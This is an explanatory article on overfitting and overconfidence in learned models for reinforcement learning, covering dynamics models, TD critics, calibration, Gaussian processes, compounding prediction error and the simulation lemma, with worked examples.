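# Overfitting on limited data and the reliability of learned models in reinforcement learning

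## What does a reinforcement learning agent learn from data, and when has it overfitted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Its task is to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. Many current agents use neural networks to predict what the world will look like after an action, or how much reward will follow it. Networks trained on few examples often predict badly, but the agent still uses those predictions to choose its actions.

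Researchers usually call this problem overfitting, a statistical term for a model learning chance features of its sample along with the underlying pattern. In reinforcement learning, the term covers at least three different failures, which need different fixes.

### States, actions and return

The half-cheetah is a flat robot in a physics simulator, with one front leg and one back leg, and its task is to run to the right as fast as it can. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation for a standard version in an open-source library of test problems, describes the robot's state with 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the body, the angles of six joints, the speeds at which all of these change, and the forward speed. An action is six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the thighs, shins and feet. Every 0.05 seconds of simulated time, the agent chooses an action and the simulator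 computes the next state. The state, action, reward and next state form one transition, and researchers measure an agent's experience by the number of transitions it has collected. An episode lasts 1,000 transitions, or 50 seconds.

The reward at each step is the forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. A cheetah running at 5 metres per second with every motor at full power therefore earns 5 − 0.6 = 4.4.

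The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy, and the point of training is to improve it. Reward at a single step is a poor guide for that, since a wild lunge can earn a high speed now and leave the cheetah on its back for the rest of the episode. Agents aim instead at the return, which adds up all later rewards and shrinks them by a factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay:

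$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 that is 15 steps ahead counts as 0.86. The weights on future rewards fade over about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, or five seconds of running for the cheetah. If the cheetah earned 4.4 at every step forever, its return would be 4.4/0.01 = 440.

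### Predicting the next state and predicting the return

A dynamics model takes the 17 state numbers and the six torques and outputs a guess at the next 17. Fitting one is ordinary supervised learning: the agent has a list of recorded transitions, and training adjusts the network's weights θ until its guesses come close to what actually happened. The simplest loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the average squared distance between the predicted and the recorded next state:

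$$L_{\text{model}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\| s'_n-f_\theta(s_n,a_n)\right\|^2$$

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, prefer a network that outputs a bell curve for the next state, with a mean μ and a covariance Σ (the spread of the curve). The loss for one transition then becomes

$$(\mu_\theta-s')^{\top}\,\Sigma_\theta^{-1}\,(\mu_\theta-s')+\log\det\Sigma_\theta$$

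The first term gives errors less weight where the predicted spread is wide, and the second term increases with the spread, so the loss is lowest when the spread matches the size of the errors. In this branch of the field, "world model" usually means a dynamics model together with a reward predictor. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models* that elsewhere in AI the term also covers general-purpose simulators, including video generators.

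The Q-function skips the question of what happens next and goes straight to what it is worth. It gives the average return that follows if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and sticks to its policy π afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\text{average of }G_t\text{ when }s_t=s,\ a_t=a\text{ and }\pi\text{ picks all later actions}$$

The network that learns it is the critic. One could train a critic by letting the cheetah run to the end of an episode and adding up the rewards, but that is often much less efficient. The usual shortcut starts from the fact that a return equals the next reward plus γ times the return from there on. So the critic's estimate for one step should agree with the reward just observed plus γ times its estimate for the following step. The mismatch is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and training lowers its square:

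$$L_{\text{TD}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(r_n+\gamma\,\bar Q(s'_n,a'_n)-Q_\theta(s_n,a_n)\Big)^2$$

Here a′ is an action the current policy picks in the next state, and Q̄ is a slightly outdated copy of the critic.

This loss is odd because it trains the critic partly on its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose the critic estimates a value of 430 for the cheetah's current state and action and 432 for the next ones, and the reward in between is 4.4. The target is 4.4 + 0.99 × 432, or about 432.1, so the TD error is about 2.1 and training nudges the 430 upwards. Only 4.4 of that target came from the simulator, and the other 427.7 came from the critic's own estimate.

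The recorded next state in the dynamics model's loss stays fixed throughout training, but a TD target changes whenever the critic's weights change, because most of the target comes from the critic. It also changes when the policy changes and picks a different a′. The agent may never have tried that a′ in that state, so the target can depend on a value for which there is no data. The overview describes the network as "chasing its own tail". The standard remedy is the outdated copy of the critic in the formula, called a target network. Engineers either freeze this copy for a while or update it as a slow running average of the critic, which slows the changes in the target but does not eliminate them.

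### Where the data comes from, and how much there is

Agents that learn only a critic or a policy are model-free. Model-based agents first learn the dynamics, then use them either to look ahead before each action or to generate simulated experience for training a policy. They can need much less real data. On a half-cheetah task, Chua and colleagues matched the final performance of two leading model-free methods, using 8 times fewer transitions than one and 125 times fewer than the other. But model-based agents also depend on the model being accurate. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), which trained agents on video games, the policy practised for about 15 million steps inside the learned model and about 100,000 in the real game. The paper calls the direct effect of the real steps on the policy negligible, so the policy learned the model's errors as if they were true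 of the game.

An online agent keeps acting while it learns. If its critic overrates a manoeuvre, the cheetah will eventually try it, and the worse-than-predicted result will be added to the data. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, such as another controller's logs, so it never gets this correction. Many online agents also store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient updates (single adjustments of the weights) per new transition. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.25 for DQN, the 2015 agent that learned Atari games from the screen image, and 8 for the best results of BBF, a 2023 successor designed for limited data. At a ratio of 8, an agent makes about 800,000 updates over 100,000 steps.

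The best-known definition of "limited data" is the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. It follows the experiments in the 2019 Atari paper, which allowed 102,400 interactions, or 114 minutes of play. The smallest network that Feigenbaum and colleagues trained on this much data has about 39 million weights, roughly 390 for every step of experience. Agents that control simulated robots usually get more steps. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) follows the convention of 500,000 steps per task when the agent receives the state as numbers and a million when it receives images.

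Real robots get less data, because every attempt takes time and some damage the hardware. In *DayDreamer* (2022), a four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in one hour. In *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data*, Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil (2024) trained another to walk at 0.98 metres per second after 18,000 steps, but they built the known equations of rigid-body motion into the model, so the network had to learn only the forces that could not be derived from them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) used recorded demonstrations to help teach a small humanoid to dribble a ball into a goal in 30 minutes. At 100 steps per second, neighbouring states are nearly identical, so 18,000 steps contain far less information than 18,000 independent observations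 would.

### Measuring the gap

The textbook test for overfitting is to hold some data back. Training error is the average loss on the transitions used for fitting, validation error is the average loss on held-out transitions from the same source, and the generalisation gap is the difference between them. *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the classic pattern of overfitting in offline agents trained for up to a million iterations on datasets of different sizes. The policy network had the lowest training error and the highest validation error when trained on 5,000 examples. Validation error was lowest with a million examples.

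This test is easy to interpret for a dynamics model but harder to interpret for a critic, because the held-out targets also depend on the critic's own estimates. Suppose a critic overrates every state and action by 100, and the discount factor is 0.99. Its targets are then too high by 99, so the overestimate shifts the TD error by only 1, on training and held-out data alike. A critic can therefore have a low validation TD error even when its values are far off. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) use validation TD error as their central measurement in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, but concede that the changing objective makes it hard to say exactly how much overfitting there is.

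*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) saved the sequence of Q-functions from one normal training run, then refitted each of them with different amounts of data, keeping the targets the same every time. More samples gave lower validation error, which confirms that critics can overfit in the ordinary sense. Larger networks still did better than small ones, because lack of capacity hurt the small networks more than overfitting hurt the large ones.

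A held-out set also cannot show why a prediction is uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system, such as a foot slipping or a sensor jittering, which makes the same action in the same state lead to different results. More data gives a better estimate of that randomness but doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine how the system behaves, and it disappears as data accumulates. The simulated cheetah has almost no aleatoric uncertainty, because the physics engine always returns the same next state for the same state and torques, so more data could remove nearly all of a model's uncertainty about it. The bell-curve network of Chua and colleagues captures only aleatoric uncertainty, and they warn that the variance it outputs is arbitrary far from the training data.

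### Three failures with one name

In its original sense, overfitting means fitting noise. The network fits random details of the training set, so its error is low on the training set but high on new transitions from the same source. If a robot is deterministic, its dynamics model mostly avoids this problem, but its critic can still overfit because TD targets contain noise from a randomly sampled action and from the target network's temporary errors. More data helps, as does regularisation, which is any technique that keeps a network from fitting the training data too closely. Weight decay, for example, does this by keeping the weights small.

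A network can also predict held-out data well and still be wrong elsewhere, because the data doesn't determine what it should predict there. Suppose all the cheetah's transitions come from a slow shuffle. Two dynamics models may predict held-out shuffling equally well and disagree completely about a gallop. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this in image recognition, language processing and medicine, where models with equally strong held-out scores behaved very differently once in use. None of its examples is a control problem, but underspecification is, if anything, worse for a learning agent, because improving the policy means leaving the states it has data on. Weight decay favours a smoother function among the many that fit, but the data can't show whether the smoother one is right. Data from the gallop would help, as would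 knowledge from outside the data, like the equations of motion that Levy and colleagues built in. Without either, the agent can try to detect where its predictions are unreliable and avoid those states.

In the remaining case, the critic does not fit even its own training data, because its estimates feed into their own targets and grow without limit. A clear example is Baird's counterexample, a toy problem from 1995 that the 2024 overview describes. It has seven states and the reward is always zero, so the true value of every state is zero, which the value function can represent exactly by setting its eight weights to zero. Yet if the data comes from a different policy than the one being evaluated, TD learning drives the weights to infinity. The rewards have no noise and there is already enough data and capacity, so more transitions of the same kind would not help. Something similar happens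 in full-sized agents. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) greatly increased the number of updates per transition and found inflated Q-values on both familiar and unfamiliar data. They traced the inflation to overestimates for untried actions, which the optimiser's momentum then amplified, and they restored learning by rescaling the network's internal features to a fixed length.

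A drop in performance alone does not show that an agent has overfitted. When Feigenbaum and colleagues widened BBF's network to about 210 million weights, its typical score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 of human level. They say overfitting is the likely cause. They may well be right, but diverging value estimates could produce the same drop.

Even the gap between training and validation error can be a misleading sign of memorisation. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained critics of several sizes on a simulated humanoid and varied the batch size, the number of transitions averaged in each update. In the small networks, larger batches lowered the training TD error but, past a certain point, raised the validation TD error, as if the networks were fitting noise. They call this TD-overfitting and argue that it has little to do with memorisation.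 In their explanation, a small network cannot adjust its value for one state without disturbing others, so each update worsens the targets for transitions outside the batch. The larger networks had lower validation error in these experiments, contrary to the standard advice to make an overfitted network smaller.

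## Why is a network trained on few examples confident where it is wrong?

A dynamics model can easily have more weights than its dataset has numbers to predict. In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) used a half-cheetah model with two hidden layers of 500 units, or about 277,000 weights. They first trained it on 10,000 transitions from random actions. Their version of the cheetah has 23 state variables, so the network had 230,000 numbers to predict, most of them barely different from their values one time step earlier. Many functions can fit a dataset like that about equally well and still give different predictions away from the data.

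Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the loss stops falling. It returns one of these functions, and a different random start would have returned another. The agent receives only the final weights, which contain no information about the alternatives. Even if the data covers only a slow shuffle, the network outputs a next state for a gallop, with as many decimal places as it gives for the shuffle.

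In principle, Bayesian statistics solves this problem by keeping every function that fits the data, weighting each by its plausibility, and using the spread of their predictions as the epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, states that this uncertainty should be close to zero on inputs like the training data, higher elsewhere, and lower as the training set grows. A single network has no such spread. It can at most output a variance for its own prediction, and training tends to make that variance too small.

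### How training shrinks the variance

Take the bell-curve loss from the previous section and apply it to one output, such as the cheetah's forward speed. If the network's mean misses the recorded value by *e* and its variance is *v*, the loss for that transition is

$$L(v)=\frac{e^2}{v}+\log v$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *v* to zero gives v = e², so the best variance is the squared error on the training data. The loss at that variance is 1 + log e². As the mean gets closer to the recorded value and the variance shrinks along with the error, the loss falls towards minus infinity.

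Suppose the network's predictions are off by 0.01 on its training transitions and by 0.1 on new ones. A variance of 0.01 would match the new errors, but it gives a training loss of about −4.6, while a variance of 0.0001 gives −8.2. Training therefore moves the predicted variance towards 0.0001. With that variance, the errors on new transitions are ten standard deviations and the loss is about 91, where the larger variance would have given −3.6.

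Stopping training early limits overconfidence. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers and language models answering multiple-choice questions. Early in training, the probabilities they assigned to their answers were better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the answers were right. Later training added little accuracy but a lot of calibration error. A classifier has no variance output, but it can similarly lower its loss by pushing probabilities towards 1 on examples it already gets right.

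For the simulated cheetah, a variance near zero is in one sense correct, because there is almost no aleatoric uncertainty. But an agent is mistaken if it treats this variance as the likely size of the model's error, which also depends on how much the data left undetermined.

### Ten transitions and eight parameters

Linear regression shows how large the effect can be, because every quantity has a formula. Suppose the true output is a weighted sum of *p* input features plus noise with variance σ², and one fits the *p* weights by least squares to *n* transitions. The fit has *p* directions in which it can bend towards the noise. The leftover errors, or residuals, keep only the part of the noise in the other n − p directions, so their squares add up to (n − p)σ² on average. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the noise variance, which is what the bell-curve loss aims for, divides that sum by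 *n*:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\sigma^2\right]=\frac{n-p}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

With 10 transitions and 8 parameters, the estimate averages 20% of the true noise.

The weights themselves are also wrong, which adds error at any new input *x*. If the rows of a matrix *X* hold the training inputs, the variance of the error in predicting a new outcome is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x\right)$$

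The added term depends on where *x* lies. If all the features are independent draws from a standard bell curve, it averages p/(n − p − 1), which is 8 in this example. The real error variance is then 9σ², while the fitted model reports 0.2σ². That is 45 times too small, or nearly 7 times too small as a standard deviation. More data closes the gap quickly:

| Transitions (8 parameters) | Reported variance | Actual variance on new data | Ratio |
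|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20σ² | 9.0σ² | 45 |
| 20 | 0.60σ² | 1.7σ² | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.92σ² | 1.09σ² | 1.2 |

These figures apply to new inputs from the same source as the training inputs. Doubling an input's distance from the origin quadruples the added term, so an agent that moves into unfamiliar states does worse than the figures in the table.

Statisticians correct both problems by dividing by n − p and adding the extra term. Neither correction applies directly to a network with more weights than data points. When p = n, the fit passes through every point, so the residuals and the estimated noise are zero. When p > n, n − p is negative and the matrix XᵀX has no inverse.

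### Outside the training data

The loss constrains the variance only on the training inputs. Chua and colleagues note that the network usually outputs the logarithm of the variance, which the software then exponentiates to get a positive number. On unfamiliar states, they saw the variance occasionally collapse to zero or grow towards infinity.

The network's structure helps explain this. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, the network is a linear function plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that as an input is multiplied by an ever larger number α, the pattern of active units eventually stops changing. Beyond that point, each output changes linearly with α, as a +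 bα.

When the model predicts a speed, it extends whatever slope it has in that last region, whether or not the true speed follows it. The problem is worse for a log-variance, because the variance becomes exp(a + bα), which shrinks exponentially if *b* is negative and grows exponentially if *b* is positive, and no data that far out determines the sign of *b*. Chua and colleagues used swish, a smoothed version of the ReLU that also becomes linear for large inputs.

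One fix is to clamp the variance, roughly, between the lowest and highest values that the network outputs on its training data. This stops the variance from collapsing or exploding, which keeps the planner running. But an unfamiliar state can then never get a larger variance than the noisiest familiar one, so the variance still doesn't measure how little the network knows about a state.

Hein and colleagues mainly studied classifiers, which turn one score per class into probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum. Far from the data, every score is a straight line in α, the factor that multiplies the input. The gap between the score with the largest slope and the others grows without limit, so the probability of that class tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have the same slopes. To test it, they multiplied images of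 random noise by a growing constant until a network gave one class 99.9% probability. The median constant was between 1.5 and 28 for networks trained on four image datasets.

A robot's joint angles and speeds are bounded, as are a photograph's pixel values, so real inputs can't reach the limit. But confidence can be too high well inside those bounds. Hein and colleagues trained a network on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its top probability averaged 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, far above the 10% that would express total ignorance. Training networks to assign equal probabilities to noise images helped a good deal, but every network still reached 99.9% once the constant was large enough. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) guarantees against such high confidence in the original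 classes by adding an extra class that dominates them far from the data.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a model that does keep track of the alternatives. Its starting point is a kernel, k(x, x′), which sets how closely the outputs at two inputs should agree. A common choice falls off with the squared distance between them. Given noisy observations at inputs *X*, the variance of the function at a new input is

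$$k(x,x)-k(x,X)\left[k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\right]^{-1}k(X,x)$$

The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the amount that the data removes. With one noiseless observation and the kernel exp(−d²/2), where *d* is the distance between inputs, the variance is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0 at the observation, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. Far from the observation, the second term approaches 0 and the model is about as uncertain as it was before any data.

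PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) uses this property for control. It fits a Gaussian process to the recorded transitions, predicts a distribution over future states for each candidate policy, and scores the policy on that distribution. The distribution widens where there is little data, so a policy cannot score well just because it works under one possible version of the dynamics. Chua and colleagues found that a later method of this kind slightly outperformed their own neural networks on the cart-pole task, in which a sliding cart swings up a pole.

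They could not run it on their three harder tasks. The matrix k(X, X) has a row and a column for every transition, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of transitions. Going from a thousand transitions to a hundred thousand multiplies that work by a million and increases the matrix from a million entries to ten billion, which take up about 80 gigabytes at standard precision. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) suggests Gaussian processes for roughly 1,000 points or fewer and neural-network methods above that. High-dimensional states are also an obstacle. The largest PILCO task that Nagabandi and colleagues could find had 11 dimensions, while their own largest had 49. The usual kernels also assume that nearby inputs give nearby outputs, which poorly describes a foot hitting the ground.

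Exact Gaussian processes can work very well when there is enough computing power to run them. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compared five methods on a fluid-dynamics problem. When the training data covered the whole input range, an exact Gaussian process gave the best uncertainty estimates and had about a twentieth of the error of the next most accurate method.

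Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested how uncertain models are far from their training data. They created two-dimensional classification problems with known true probabilities and trained six methods on 250 to 10,000 points, nearly all within a few dozen units of the centre. They then tested predictions at distances of about 100 and 700 to 1,000 units. Three of the four neural-network methods, including an ensemble (several networks trained separately), gave almost zero uncertainty at both distances, whatever the size of the training set, while the Gaussian process gave more.

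But the Gaussian process's uncertainty far from the data also fell when the training set grew, even though none of the new points were nearby. The extra data had changed the kernel's overall scale, which sets the uncertainty everywhere. A Gaussian process is uncertain far from its data because of the kernel someone chose, and a badly fitting kernel can make it overconfident too.

### Does more data help?

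The textbook expectation is that both error and overconfidence fall as the dataset grows. For error the evidence is good, though the improvement can be very slow. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, trained dynamics networks on 2,000 to 200,000 transitions from an artificial environment with 12 state numbers, repeating each size 100 times. The squared error on held-out transitions followed

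$$\text{error}\approx 0.34\,N^{-0.11}$$

A hundred times more data therefore cut the error by only 40%, and halving the error would take about 550 times more data. The same hundredfold increase cut the error about 83-fold for a network that predicted the reward, which is a single number.

Lack of data is probably not the only reason for the slow rate. The environment passes every next state through a curved function that keeps it between −1 and 1, and the learned networks have no such function at their output. Some of the remaining error may come from this mismatch, which no amount of data would remove. The exponent of 0.11 is specific to this environment and this network, and there is no reason to expect the same value for a robot.

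The evidence on overconfidence comes from other kinds of prediction, and it is mixed. In the toy problems of Grefsrud and colleagues, all six methods were reasonably well calibrated near the bulk of the data and improved with more data. *Direct Learning of Calibration-Aware Uncertainty for Neural PDE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that approximate physical equations, also reports that uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. However, its method specifically trains the uncertainty to reflect the gap between training and held-out error.

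With ordinary training, more data does not reliably reduce overconfidence. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) fine-tuned a text classifier on increasing shares of a dataset. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 5% of the data and by 6.6 points with all of it, although the gap varied by about as much between repeated runs. In astronomy, *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) increased a training set from about 500,000 to 2 million simulated images and found no detectable drop in overconfidence. The classifier still needed recalibration, a correction of its probabilities after training.

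A bigger dataset makes a network more accurate but doesn't necessarily make its confidence match its accuracy. In the least-squares table, more data does both because the number of parameters stays at eight. A large network has enough weights that its training errors can stay small even on the bigger dataset.

### Plain networks can still be good enough

Nagabandi and colleagues got their cheetah to run despite these problems, although their network output a single next state with no variance and so could not express uncertainty. After the 10,000 random transitions, they let the agent act, added 9,000 new transitions, retrained, and repeated this seven times, which produced a steady forward gait. A simulated swimmer learned to move forward with 20 times less data than a leading model-free method needed. Using only random data, a four-legged "ant" learned to follow arbitrary paths after 700,000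 steps, 14% of what the model-free method needed just to walk forward steadily.

Replanning at every step limited the harm from the model's errors. Before each action, the agent tried thousands of random action sequences in the model, picked the best, carried out only its first action, and then planned again from the state it actually reached. A wrong prediction could therefore spoil one step without committing the agent to the rest of the plan. The new data also came from the states the agent visited, where errors mattered.

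*Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (Rochkoulets, De Jonghe and Ishteva, 2026) reports similar results with networks of 4 to 16 hidden units. On three of five simulated tasks, plain networks that started from at most 50 transitions took one to four episodes to come close to a planner that used the true physics. On cart-pole, they stayed far behind the planner for all ten episodes, while the paper's method, which sets the initial weights from the derivatives of the true dynamics, was close from the third episode.

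Plain networks do limit performance. Nagabandi and colleagues' purely model-based agents earned lower final rewards than the best model-free agents. In Chua and colleagues' comparison of model types, networks without any uncertainty performed worst, and adding a variance output helped even though the simulator was deterministic. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) also describes deterministic networks as prone to overfitting the sparse data at the start of training. An overconfident model can be useful if the agent keeps correcting it, but agents get more out of the same data when the model represents uncertainty better.

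A network also doesn't have to be small to generalise from little data. In the earlier example with 10 transitions, error in the weights adds an average variance of 8σ² with 8 parameters, and the average is infinite with 9, 10 or 11. With more than 10 parameters, infinitely many settings of the weights fit every point exactly. If training picks the one with the smallest weights, the added variance for n transitions and p parameters becomes σ²n/(p − n − 1), which is 1.1σ² at 20 parameters and 0.11σ² at 100. This rise and second fall in error is called double descent.

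Keeping the weights small makes the fit miss part of the real pattern, but it can still be the better choice. If the outcome depends equally on 100 features, a model that uses only 8 of them leaves the effects of the other 92 as noise, and its squared error on new data is at least eight times that of the 100-parameter model. With only ten transitions, both models predict poorly. Large networks are not linear regressions, but results with them are often similar. In *Pretrained Approximators for Low-Thrust Trajectory Cost and Reachability* (2026), larger networks predicted a spacecraft's fuel use more accurately, and the best size did not depend on the amount of data.

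Double descent does not improve the reported variance, however. With 10 or more parameters, the fit passes through all ten points, so the residuals and the estimated noise are zero. This is true both at 11 parameters, where the predictions are terrible, and at 100, where they are much better.

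## How far ahead can a learned dynamics model predict?

A dynamics model predicts one step at a time. To look further ahead, the agent feeds each predicted state back into the model as the next input, so errors in earlier predictions carry over into later ones. Researchers call this compounding error.

Suppose a single number *s* describes a system and shrinks by 5% at every step, so the true rule is s′ = 0.95s. A network has learned s′ = 1.02s instead. Starting from s = 1, the truth after one step is 0.95 and the prediction is 1.02, an error of 0.07. After 50 steps the truth is 0.08 and the prediction is 2.69. A second network, which has learned s′ = 0.88s, makes an equally large error on the first step but does much better in the long run:

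| Steps | Truth (0.95) | First network (1.02) | Error | Second network (0.88) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.13 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 2.69 | 2.61 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

A test of one-step accuracy would give both networks the same score. They differ in where their rollouts go. If ŝ is the first network's current prediction, its next error is

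$$1.02\,\hat s-0.95\,s=0.95\,(\hat s-s)+0.07\,\hat s$$

The first term on the right is the old error, which shrinks by 5%. The second is a new error equal to 7% of the predicted state. The first network's predictions keep growing, so its new errors grow too. Its rollout ends at 2.69, which the real system never reaches from 1 and which the training data may not contain. The second network's predictions shrink towards zero, and so do its new errors.

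### Stable and unstable systems

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general limit on this growth. Suppose that no one-step prediction is off by more than Δ, and that one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most K. After *n* steps, the error is at most

$$\Delta\left(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}\right)$$

Here K can describe either the real system or the model, whichever has the smaller value. With Δ = 0.01, the limit is:

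| Steps | K = 0.95 | K = 1 | K = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 26 |

When K is below 1, earlier errors shrink with each step, and the total error never exceeds Δ/(1 − K), which is 0.2 in the first column. When K is above 1, errors can grow exponentially. A robot balancing on one leg is unstable in this sense, because a tiny error in its predicted lean can grow into a predicted fall that never happens.

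In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained each network on 100 trajectories from a linear system whose stability they could set exactly. In clearly stable systems, the prediction error levelled off within a few steps. It grew quickly as the systems approached instability, and in unstable ones it diverged too fast to plot. The system's own dynamics affected the error more than the type of network did. Much of the remaining error in the stable systems arose because every trajectory responded to actions in its own random way, which no network could have learned, rather than from a lack of data. Setting the actions to zero cut the errors about 100-fold.

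### The simulation lemma

Predicted states matter to an agent mainly because they determine the predicted return. The best-known result connecting the two is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. Its simplest form assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model predicts them perfectly, and that the same policy acts in the model and in reality.

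The lemma measures the model's error in total variation, which is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If a robot slips 3% of the time and the model predicts 4%, the total variation is 0.01. Let *e* be the largest such error in any state.

Write V(s) for the true value of a state and V̂(s) for its value in the model, with P and P̂ as the true and predicted probabilities of each next state. Both values equal the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The rewards cancel when one subtracts the two equations, which leaves

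$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\left(P(s')-\hat P(s')\right)V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\left(V(s')-\hat V(s')\right)$$

The first sum is the cost of one wrong step. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and at worst the model moves a share *e* of the probability from the best state to the worst, so this sum is at most e/(1 − γ). The second sum is an average of the value errors in later states, so it can't exceed the largest value error anywhere, D. Therefore

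$$D\le\frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}+\gamma D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the limit on the error in the predicted return is 99, and the maximum return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. This result therefore doesn't rule out an error almost as large as the maximum return, even when the model misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the derivation counts some of the error more than once. It adds another *e* of misplaced probability at every step, which comes to 100% after 100 steps and keeps growing after that. They instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of it, so after *t* steps the overlap is at least (1 − e)^t, or 37% after 100 steps in this example.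 The error in return is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

This gives 49.7 instead of 99. For e = 0.001, the new limit is 9.0, close to the old limit of 9.9. For e = 0.02, the new limit is 66, while the old one is 198, nearly twice the largest possible return.

The limit cannot be tightened without more assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give a case that reaches it exactly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a machine that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 100. If the model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step that the machine breaks down for good, the predicted value falls to 50.3. The error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor to about 0.98, which roughly halves the effective horizon.

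*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tighter result to calculate a safe planning horizon. Within this horizon, a policy that beats another by more than a chosen margin in the model can't lose to it by more than that margin in reality. If the margin is 1 and e = 0.01, the horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 100 steps would require a model error of about 0.0001.

### Why the worst case can mislead

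Asadi and colleagues point out that total variation equals 1 whenever the prediction and the truth have no outcomes in common, however close they are. The simulated cheetah always moves to exactly one next state, so a model that predicts a speed of 5.001 metres per second when the true speed is 5 has e = 1. Even the tighter limit then allows an error of 99 out of 100, the same as for a model that predicts a somersault.

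The worst case also requires every error to do as much damage as possible. In the broken-machine example, all the misplaced probability goes to a state that is worth nothing and that the machine can never leave. A walking robot usually recovers from a small stumble, and some of the model's errors cancel each other out.

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) argues that compounding is wrongly blamed for a different problem. One of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) in the lemma is the maximum return. As a share of that maximum, the error grows only linearly with the horizon, which is generally the best a method that learns from single transitions can do. Many model-free methods have worse guarantees.

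Jiang suspects that the problem is the one-step error instead. The lemma requires a small total variation, but most neural models are trained to minimize squared distance, which can be small even when total variation is large. A network that predicts images can have a low squared error and still produce images that the real game could never show. Its next prediction then starts from an impossible input. Jiang cites 2017 experiments by Erik Talvitie in which learned models did this, and their errors accumulated badly.

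Squared distance works well when the value function is smooth. If the value changes by at most L for each unit of distance, an error of distance *d* in the predicted next state changes its estimated value by at most L × d. A small error in the cheetah's forward speed probably has little effect on the value, but an error of the same size in the height of a foot could decide whether the robot clears a step or trips over it.

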